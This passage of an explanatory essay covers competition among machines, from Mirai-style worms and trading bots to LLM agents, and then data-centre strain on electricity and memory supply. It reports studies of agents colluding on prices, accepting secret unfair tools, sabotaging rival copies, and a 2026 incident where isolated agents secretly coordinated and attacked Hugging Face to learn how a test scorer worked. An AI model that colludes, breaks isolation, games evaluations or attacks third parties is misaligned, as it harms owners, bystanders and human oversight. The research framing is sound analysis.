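The malware Mirai appeared in 2016 and infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It removed competing malware and then closed the access point it had used, so that other malware couldn't displace it. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. Attackers used it that October against Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. After one of Mirai's creators published the code, other people wrote their own versions, which competed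 for the same devices.

The successful variants in these contests reached a computer early and kept others out. The computer's owner gained little, because a mining program that removes a rival takes over the processor time the rival was using, and the owner still pays for the electricity.

### Why worms haven't evolved on their own

Worms have copied themselves an enormous number of times, yet no known worm has developed a major new ability without a programmer's help. One reason is that computers rarely miscopy a file, and most copying errors break the program.

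Some malware changes its appearance with every copy so that security software won't recognise it, but its programmers designed it to change nothing else. Selection can then favour better disguises, while the program's behaviour stays the same. A single software update can also eliminate a worm's niche.

A minor exception appeared in the 1990s, when antivirus researchers found Word document viruses that copying faults had damaged but not disabled. Nobody had written these variants, and some spread. But they had lost parts they didn't need for copying and gained nothing new.

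Malware that contains a language model might escape some of these limits, because its copies could pass on useful notes, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

### What would happen if the programmers stopped?

Trading programs, blockchain bots and malware clearly compete, but people play a part in their evolution. If every programmer stopped work tomorrow, trading programs would go on racing for the same opportunities and bots would go on filling blocks, at least until market conditions changed enough for them to lose money. Worms can last longer. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still infecting old computers more than a decade later, long after its creators had abandoned it.

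But the arms races would almost stop. Some trading programs adjust themselves to new data, but only in ways their designers allowed for, and none could order a faster cable or design a new chip.

| Population | Does it copy itself? | Where do new variants come from? | What removes the losers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs | No | Engineers, and some automatic adjustment | Firms that stop paying for them |
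| Blockchain bots | No | Their operators | Operators, when fees exceed profits |
| Worms | Yes | Programmers, and automatic disguises | Rivals, security software and updates |

A trading program that wins races earns money for a firm, which then decides whether to run more programs like it. Selection among these programs is strong and useful variants appear all the time, but people do the copying. Worms copy themselves but produce almost no useful variants. An independent machine ecology would need self-copying and a steady supply of useful variants, and none of these populations has both.

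The trading and blockchain cases are therefore best seen as competition between people who use machines, with results that resemble an evolutionary arms race. They are also easier to change, because a batch auction or a minimum fee alters what the machines' owners earn, and the owners can respond by spending less on speed or sending fewer transactions. Such rules have no effect on a worm whose authors have gone, so defenders have to repair or replace the computers it infects.

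## Would rivalry among machines protect people?

A worm that deletes its rival does little for the owner of the infected computer. But some writers expect rivalry among more capable machines to protect people, because machines could monitor each other faster and more closely than people could monitor them. The outcome depends largely on whether the machines gain more by exposing each other or by cooperating, and on who rewards them.

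### The case for setting machines against each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that only competition among the powerful has ever restrained them. Lawyers attack other lawyers' cases, and companies watch their competitors for cheating. He expects that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so he wants people to reward them for reporting each other. The reward could be memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

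A program that can split into any number of copies is hard to punish, so Brin proposes that every powerful system keep an identifying core in one specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival systems could check for this core and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. In a blog post about the essay, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he lists the alternatives he thinks lead to disaster: AI as a corporate slave, as an ever-expanding blob, or as one all-powerful system.

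The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, without giving AI systems identities. He would divide large tasks among many separate AI services. Some compete to propose plans and others to criticise them, people choose a plan, and specialised agents carry it out while other systems monitor them. People don't have to trust any single service, as long as the untrustworthy ones can't coordinate a deception.

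Drexler thinks such an agreement is hard to reach among many systems with different histories and aims, especially if they can't communicate freely and one defector can ruin the plan. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. He expects developers to choose most of the safer conditions anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers.

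The usual reply is that people shouldn't count on their arrangements to keep 20 far more capable systems from cooperating if all 20 could gain by it. Drexler's argument is good evidence that safe arrangements are possible, but it doesn't show how many of the machines in an open economy would work under them.

### Bystanders to a contest

Both proposals assume that machines compete by doing something useful for people, but machines that compete directly for resources needn't do that. Trees in a dense forest compete mainly with other trees for light, and the grass underneath dies in the shade whichever tree wins. The coexistence condition in the Lotka–Volterra equations offers little protection either, since people can satisfy it and still lose nearly everything.

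A contest can also use up the resources that people need. In a model by the economist Gordon Tullock, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends whatever maximises its own expected gain, together they spend

V × (n − 1) / n

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten together spend 90% of it. If they spend electricity and chips, people lose the use of these no matter who wins. Drexler wants many rivals because that makes collusion harder, but in this kind of contest more rivals also increase the waste.

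Competition can also put those that show restraint at a disadvantage. Suppose firms in a market make a 4% profit on sales, and one spends an additional 5% of its sales to keep its data centres from overheating a river. It loses money and will eventually close unless customers pay extra or a law makes its competitors do the same. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI agents in his evolutionary argument.

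In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition among automated companies might lead to "multipolar failure", a disaster that no single actor causes or can stop. In his story, companies automate their management and production step by step, and those that keep people involved fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

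AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives a milder example. Shoppers today don't compare every price, so a company can treat its workers better than it has to and charge slightly more. If AI tools always found the lowest price, the company might lose that freedom, and its workers would lose far more than each customer gained. But AI Impacts points out that nobody has identified a past case in which such competition threatened humanity's survival, and that AI could make some races less intense. Rivals race hardest when they are unsure who is ahead, so with better information, the one that is behind might stop.

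*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. Making every agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

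Cutting off communication between agents makes collusion harder, but it can also cause miscoordination. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

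### When rivals stop competing

Economists have a simple account of when competing sellers will keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 14 for one round, after which both charge the competitive price for good. Let δ be how much a seller values next round's profit compared with this round's. Keeping the high price is worth 10 / (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ). The high price lasts if

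10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.5

A seller that values next round's profit less than half as much as this round's will undercut. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, because the seller then profits from undercutting for two rounds. Collusion should therefore be harder when one seller is impatient or can't see what the other charges.

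*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and observed their own sales and profits, but had no information about how demand depended on price. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. They also varied the agents' access to competitors' past prices.

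| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices only when those differences interfered with coordination. A difference in model size hardly helped customers, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller made things worse for customers, and the price came close to the competitive level only when there were five sellers.

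Anthropic's results are less encouraging about whether having more sellers protects buyers. It put three to eight agents with identical costs in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings when Anthropic removed every direct channel. The two studies used different models and markets, so they don't establish how many sellers are enough, but five may be too few.

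Agents will also join secret alliances when offered the means. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered 12 models a private channel or secret strategic hints in two four-player games. One was a bluffing game, and in the other, players gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

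The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. When the offer left out the words about unfairness, however, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version. A safety test that labels the misconduct may therefore mostly measure how models respond to the label. But secret alliances are a normal part of many games, so accepting one here is weaker evidence of bad character than accepting one in a real market would be.

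The same experiment offers some support for Drexler, because one partner's refusal can block an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints every time, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of the alliances went ahead.

### Should copies help each other?

Copies of one program might seem the least likely of all machines to restrain each other. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours helping a relative. An inherited tendency to help spreads if

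r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same inherited trait. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for exact copies in a population that also contains other lineages.

Suppose a program gives up processor time that it could have used to make three copies of itself, and another program uses the time to make five. If the two are exact copies, relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 5, which is more than 3, so selection favours helping. If they were related like siblings, r × b would be 2.5, and selection would favour keeping the processor time. Between unrelated programs, r × b is zero, so selection never favours this kind of sacrifice.

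Hamilton's rule in this form ignores what happens to the additional copies. Helping produced two more copies than not helping, and if the server is already full, they have to displace two other programs. If rₑ is the helper's relatedness to the displaced programs, the condition becomes

r × b − c − rₑ × (b − c) > 0

The lineage fills the server whether the additional copies displace strangers or other exact copies. Exact copies still gain 2 by helping when strangers are displaced (rₑ = 0), but the gain falls to 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 when other exact copies are displaced (rₑ = 1).

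More generally, if the displaced programs are as closely related to the helper as the recipient is, then rₑ equals r and the left side reduces to −c × (1 − r). The benefit b drops out, so increasing it can't make helping worthwhile. In 1992 the mathematical biologist Peter Taylor showed that this cancellation is exact in a simple model where offspring tend to stay near their parents. Living among relatives makes helping more valuable, but competing with them for space removes the advantage.

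If machines did evolve by natural selection, copies would therefore have the most reason to help each other while their lineage was spreading onto hardware that other programs or people were using, and the least once it had filled everything within reach. This order would be bad for people, who would face a united lineage during its expansion and benefit from competition among its copies only afterwards, if at all.

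Trained agents needn't follow either rule. The rules describe which traits spread over many generations, and developers haven't selected today's agents for how many copies they leave. An agent's instructions can matter much more than its relatedness to another agent. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None of them initially had any information about the others, and they fought even though their relatedness, r, was 1.

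Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each of several Claude models. With every model, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or didn't end within the four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first won by force and then restored the others' access.

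A truce can also be bad for the owners. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its language. In many other runs, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide, which is closer to what the owners would have wanted.

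### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

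The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. People had accidentally given many of them exercises that couldn't be solved in the required way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's data. METR thinks this mattered more to them than stealing answers. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without knowing how one worked.

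Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents most often joined to learn about the scorer, and adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

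Some agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chance of passing took risks for the others, running experiments that could end their runs but might produce useful information. Recruiters looked for such agents and argued that they had nothing left to lose while hundreds of others could benefit. In Hamilton's rule, that argument corresponds to a low c (the actor's loss) and a high b (the others' gain), but no agent left more copies of itself as a result. One investigator told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour better than kinship does.

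The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise on a large scale without being told to. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. The group also developed rules for who controlled shared tools, though these sometimes broke down and led to disputes. So agents can cooperate even in large numbers, and isolating them protects people only if the isolation holds.

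The incident in OpenAI's test is much weaker evidence about rivals. One agent's success took nothing away from another, so the agents had little reason to compete. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a single internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Brin and Drexler want systems with opposed interests, and the test contained none. We also can't estimate from one incident how often this happens, although one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot.

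### Can AI systems catch each other lying?

METR's inquiry itself used AI systems to check other AI systems. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a change to a company's code without making clear that the change was harmful or that it was disguised. METR found no case of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out.

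METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in six days. This supports both Brin's claim that only machines can keep up with machines and Drexler's insistence that the checker should differ from the system it checks.

Anthropic tested lie detection more directly. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

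Exposing a problem also requires others to listen. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A group like this could outvote an agent that correctly reports misconduct.

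Separate checks can still find flaws that one large check misses. Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and had other agents independently search assigned parts of the same projects. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger effort had missed, even though both used the same model.

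### When rivalry helps people

Rivalry among machines is most likely to help people if the machines have different owners whose interests conflict. An auditor's agent that earns more when it finds fraud has a reason to look for it. But two companies that rent the same model may get agents with the same blind spots. And if both companies profit from a high price, their interests no longer conflict, and their agents may collude to keep it high. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* argues that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent this kind of collusion, and that designers have to change the rules under which the agents interact.

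People also need to see what the machines do, but it can be harmful for the machines to see each other's conduct equally well. In the pricing example, collusion became harder when undercutting took longer to notice. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to encourage competition, but prices instead rose by 15 to 20% within a year. Giving detailed records of machines' behaviour to regulators and independent auditors would be safer than publishing them for every competitor.

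Finally, people have to control what the machines are competing for. Suppose ten machines conspire to divert 1,000 units of processor time and share it equally. A reward of 150 units for exposing the plan would exceed each machine's share of 100. But the other nine would lose 900 if the plan failed, so they could offer an informer up to that amount, on top of its share, to keep quiet. The reward would then have to exceed 1,000, the value of the whole plan, and a reward that large might also encourage false accusations. People can offer that much while they own most of the processors. If machines came to own them, the conspirators could offer an informer more than people could.

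## Are machines already taking resources from people?

People still own nearly all the processors, but these need electricity, memory chips and network capacity that other people want too. In some places, the effect on them is now large enough to measure. It is less clear whether this counts as competition with machines, because companies buy these resources to serve human customers.

### How much electricity data centres use

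The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030. The IEA puts data centres' share of the world's electricity at 1.5% in 2025 and about 3% in 2030. These totals cover AI as well as services such as e-mail, online banking and video.

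Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, while the world's total use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But because data centres started from a small base, they added about 70 terawatt-hours, less than a tenth of the world's increase.

In the R* argument, machines that needed less of a resource multiplied until they had used up what they saved. Something similar is happening with AI, although companies and their customers drive the growth. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total use still rises because more people use AI and ask for more demanding work. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

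World averages also hide local shortages. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the OECD's *Wired for power* (2026), and needs it all in one place. Data centres use 22% of Ireland's electricity, according to The Next Web's *The EU is asking households to cut electricity use during peak hours*. Congestion on the Irish grid led to what Ember's *Grids for data centres* calls a de facto moratorium on new data centres in Dublin until 2028. The European Commission has asked households to use less electricity at peak times, citing the growth of AI data centres as one reason.

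### How a shortage reaches household bills

The best-measured case is PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Power stations there earn money both for generating electricity and for being available when demand peaks. PJM buys this availability, called capacity, in auctions that it normally holds about three years ahead. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has roughly enough for the forecast peak plus a reserve, and every accepted supplier gets the same price. The companies that sell electricity to homes pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

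Because everyone pays the same price, a small amount of extra demand can cost other customers a lot. Suppose suppliers offer 100 units of capacity at $10 each and would provide one more for $18. If customers need 100 units, they pay $1,000. If a new data centre needs one more unit, the price for all 101 rises to $18 and the total to $1,818. The data centre pays $18 of the additional $818, and the existing customers pay the other $800.

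Something close to this happened in the auction for 2026–27. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, compares the result with an estimate that leaves out large new users, mostly data centres. Including them raised suppliers' revenue by 82.1% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. Without the auction's temporary price cap, revenue would have risen by 278% and capacity by 5.1%.

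The price of capacity in PJM's auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29. A household that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest accounts for about $32 of capacity a year at the first price and $356 at the second. Customers are also getting less protection against shortages, since the last two auctions fell 5.6 percentage points short of PJM's 20% target for reserves.

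Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, calculates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion that the latest auction will cost, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. Its president, Joe Bowring, told Industrial Info Resources that all of PJM's customers bear this cost (*Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*).

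In the first seven months of 2026, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale electricity costs through the capacity market, or 9% of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). If a supplier passed on this amount, a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $7 more a month. The figure excludes any effect data centres have on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges. Actual bills vary by state, utility and customer (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*, 2026).

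A megawatt-hour cost $36.96 more than in the same months of 2025, and data centres' measured effect of $10.48 accounts for at most 28% of that increase. According to Monitoring Analytics, about 60% of the rise in the first half of the year came from the price of electricity itself, which was highest in January.

Much of the capacity cost also comes from data centres that companies haven't built yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) summarises an analysis of an earlier auction, which found that forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised the price of capacity by 61%, while existing or committed ones raised it by 4%. PJM has to buy capacity years ahead, so customers pay for forecast demand whether or not it appears. Lahvis and colleagues note that in the summer of 2025, large new users drew 14% and 12% more power than forecast in two of PJM's zones, while none of the expected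 demand appeared in three others.

New data centres can even lower bills where a grid has capacity to spare. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, it costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 2 terawatt-hours without requiring new equipment, that falls to about 8.3 cents. The IEA compares this to an airline that can charge less on a route with many reliable passengers. The PJM figures apply to a grid already short of capacity, so we can't extend them to the rest of the world.

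Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else. The data centres would then have to either pay enough to get new power stations built or wait.

### Memory chips

Memory is the clearest case of AI demand reducing the supply for consumer products. AI processors need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. Manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which is more profitable. Blocks and Files' *Memory semiconductor supercycle set to run through 2028* quotes an estimate that this contributed to a 171% rise in memory prices in a year.

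Hintze, who evolved the small self-copying language models, ends his paper by asking any AI systems that read it not to make themselves evolve, because species compete for resources. He adds that the competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun already. He cites *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, which Jeroen Kusters and colleagues at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for executives in the chip and data-centre industries.

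Kusters and colleagues report that the price of memory for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and that industry observers expected it to quadruple over the year. Memory makers' sales may rise from $230 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2027, mostly through higher prices, because shipments have grown little. Computers and phones will probably cost more too. They advise companies to order carefully, secure long-term contracts and plan for several possible levels of supply.

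Hintze's source is good evidence that AI companies are outbidding other buyers of memory, but it doesn't discuss competition for energy or describe machines as rivals to people, so his claim goes further than the source does.

Consumers have probably begun to buy fewer personal computers and smartphones. Analysts had expected sales of both to grow, but now expect them to fall in 2026 because of memory prices, according to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*. The outlook roughly estimates that generative AI chips make up 0.2% of all chips sold but half of the industry's revenue. AI companies pay so much per chip that they can outbid phone makers for factory capacity.

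Forecasts of how long the shortage will last differ by several years:

| Who made the forecast | When supply might recover |
|---|---|
| IEA (high-bandwidth memory) | End of 2027 at the earliest |
| Micron, a memory maker | 2028 |
| Kusters and colleagues | 2029 or 2030 |
| Chairman of SK Hynix, a memory maker | About 2030 |

Micron has warned that the AI memory shortage will last until 2028 (Li and Yang, *Micron warns AI memory crunch to last until 2028*), and another leading supplier has warned that it will last until 2030 (APH Networks, *A Leading Supplier Warns Memory Shortage To Last Until 2030*). Both companies gain from high prices, so customers have a reason to be sceptical. But even a shortage that ended in 2028 would be fairly long compared with the chip shortages of 2008–09 and the early 2020s, which *My kingdom for a chip*, by Stewart, Hamling and colleagues, puts at about two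 years each.

### Crawlers on public websites

AI companies collect text and pictures with crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to crawlers that collect material for AI models.

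Crawlers take a lot of resources to serve because they request pages that few people visit. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but requests for obscure pages have to go to its main data centres. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, so a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to fall into that category. Not all of these bots belonged to AI companies, and the Foundation couldn't always tell which did.

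When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on Wikimedia's servers that network traffic doubled. Some connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. The Wikimedia Foundation said it could normally handle such a surge, but crawlers had already raised everyday traffic.

In October 2025, after improving its methods for detecting bots, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It partly blamed AI search tools that answer questions without sending people to Wikipedia. Wikipedia depends on its readers for donations and volunteers, so losing readers leaves it with fewer of both while its costs rise. The Foundation recovers some of the cost by selling a separate data service to large companies that benefit from Wikipedia. In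 January 2026, it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers.

Water is harder to assess. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, before the current AI boom. This doesn't prove that residents went short, and few researchers have studied the question. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, most of them from before 2025. Less than 5% of the environmental studies dealt with water, and only 1% of the well-being studies dealt with the effects of the computing itself.

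### Are people competing with machines or with each other?

The competition we have measured so far is between human uses of the same resources, and it does not resemble two species competing for food. Companies buy electricity and memory to serve customers, many of whom are ordinary people who want help with homework or code. A new aluminium smelter in PJM would raise the price of capacity by as much as a data centre that drew the same power.

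This doesn't make the loss any smaller for those who bear it. A pensioner who never uses AI may pay more for electricity so that a company in another state can answer its customers faster. But the people responsible can still change the outcome, for example by charging data centres more or refusing to connect them to the grid.

Competition also restricts AI companies. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and uncertain regulation, according to interface, a policy think tank.

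We can test whether companies or the machines themselves are competing by asking what would happen if customers and investors stopped paying for AI. Today, companies would switch off most of their AI processors, freeing electricity and memory for others. Machines that competed on their own behalf would keep buying both for as long as they could earn or steal the money.

Software can already buy some resources on its own. Cloud software can rent more servers when a website gets busy, up to a limit that the owner sets. Payment companies have begun to let AI agents spend their users' money. In both cases, a person or company provides the money and can close the account. The situation would change if agents kept what they earned, spent it on processors for more copies of themselves, and had no owner who could stop them. There is no well-documented case of agents doing this at scale.

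If machines did start taking resources on their own, the figures in this section might not show it. An electricity meter gives the same reading whether a customer or an independent agent ordered the work. To detect this, regulators would need to know who pays for each large block of computing and who has the power to stop it.

### Can supply grow fast enough?

High prices normally encourage companies to produce more, which may end a shortage. But new power stations and chip factories take years to build, and demand from AI can double in less than two years.

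Memory factories often take three to five years to build and bring up to full production, according to Deloitte. Lahvis and colleagues report that new gas-fired power stations in PJM have taken an average of 7.4 years just to get from an application to a grid connection agreement. New data centres in Europe can wait 7 to 10 years for a connection, according to Agora Energiewende's *How data centre flexibility can help solve Europe's grid bottleneck* (2026).

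The table shows how much AI-focused data centres' demand for electricity would grow during each wait, at two growth rates. The first comes from the IEA's projection that this demand will triple between 2025 and 2030. The second is 2025's growth of 50%, repeated every year. For memory factories, electricity demand is a rough stand-in for demand for chips.

| What has to happen | Time needed | Growth at the IEA's rate | Growth at 50% a year |
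|---|---|---|---|
| Build a memory factory | 3–5 years | 1.9 to 3 times | 3.4 to 7.6 times |
| Get a grid agreement for a gas plant in PJM | 7.4 years | 5 times | 20 times |
| Connect a data centre in Europe | 7–10 years | 4.7 to 9 times | 17 to 58 times |

Growth can't continue at 50% a year for a decade without the electricity to support it. Data centres can't run without a grid connection, and the IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the most extreme short-term projections less likely. The table still shows why an investor who responds to today's prices may be building for a very different market.

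PJM's high prices have so far attracted little new supply. In one recent auction, only about 350 of 134,000 megawatts came from new plants, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. PJM's forecast of data-centre demand grew from 7,927 megawatts in the auction for 2025–26 to 21,470 in the auction for 2028–29. Gas-turbine manufacturers have long order backlogs. Investors also hesitate to finance a plant that will run for decades when the auction guarantees a price for only one year and nobody knows how many of the planned data centres will open.

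More supply is coming, though. Developers of 811 power projects, with a combined capacity of about 220,000 megawatts, applied to connect in the first round of PJM's reformed process. Many may never be built, but Modo Energy's *PJM Market Outlook Report July 2026* (2026) forecasts that new gas plants will catch up with demand from 2033. Memory supply could recover sooner, and Blocks and Files mentions a possible surplus in 2028 or 2029 if demand for AI weakens. It is therefore plausible that supply will catch up within ten years, but that will do little for people paying electricity bills in 2027.

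AI might also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is nearly four times the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030. But cheaper production can lead people to consume more. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet argue that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower total energy use in the long run (Koomey 2026, *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*).

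Additional supply doesn't automatically go to households either. According to Ciani (2026), an economist at the Kiel Institute in Germany, the European Union can meet the extra demand from data centres only if demand from the rest of the economy stays largely the same. That is unlikely because heat pumps and electric cars will also need more electricity.

Part of the conflict is about when electricity is used, which is easier to change. A grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours a year, and some AI work, such as training a model, can wait. Agora Energiewende calculates that flexible operation could reduce European data centres' contribution to peak demand by up to 45% in 2035. Operators would need a reason to accept the delay, such as a faster grid connection or a much higher price at peak times.

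## What would be left for people if machines could outbid them?

Companies already outbid some households for electricity and some phone makers for memory chips, but those companies would stop if their customers stopped paying. Economists have asked what would happen if machines could multiply whenever their work brought in more than they cost to run. Many start from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows whenever wages rise above the cost of living, until the extra workers push wages back down. Incomes in most of the world have since risen far above subsistence, partly because people take decades to raise and train children, but copying a program takes minutes.

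### How copying pushes wages down to upkeep

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied Malthus's argument to uploads, computer simulations of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to do those people's jobs. Suppose an upload works as a contract lawyer. It can borrow the price of a new computer, start a copy of itself, and have the copy repay the loan out of its fees. Suppose also that clients spend $100 million a year on contracts however many lawyers there are, and that 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each. If one upload thinks a copy's life is worth living on $20,000 a year, copying continues until 5,000 lawyers share the $100 million. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, and most of the 5,000 are copies of one person.

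Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves for so little, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Hanson expected selection to favor copies that value life even when it is hard. These would become common, and investors would speed this up by lending to them first. But he didn't expect copies to become as poor as possible, because those that multiplied without regard to income would eventually lose out to those that earned more and reinvested it.

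The same steps apply to any AI agent that can do a job. Hanson told Gizmodo that a copy's wage must fall to the sum of its hardware rent, its share of the training cost, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. If a processor rents for $2 an hour and a $50 million training run produces 100,000 copies, the rent and training share come to about $18,000 for a year of round-the-clock work. A person who does the same work can't charge much more.

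Whether wages fall this far depends on which grows faster, the number of workers or the economy. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Uploaded memories*, Hanson wrote that for many thousands of years the world economy took about 900 years to double. People could multiply much faster than that, so most lived near subsistence. In the last few centuries the economy has doubled about every 15 years, and incomes have risen. Copying could increase the number of workers faster than the economy grew, even if the economy doubled every year.

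In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard model of growth:

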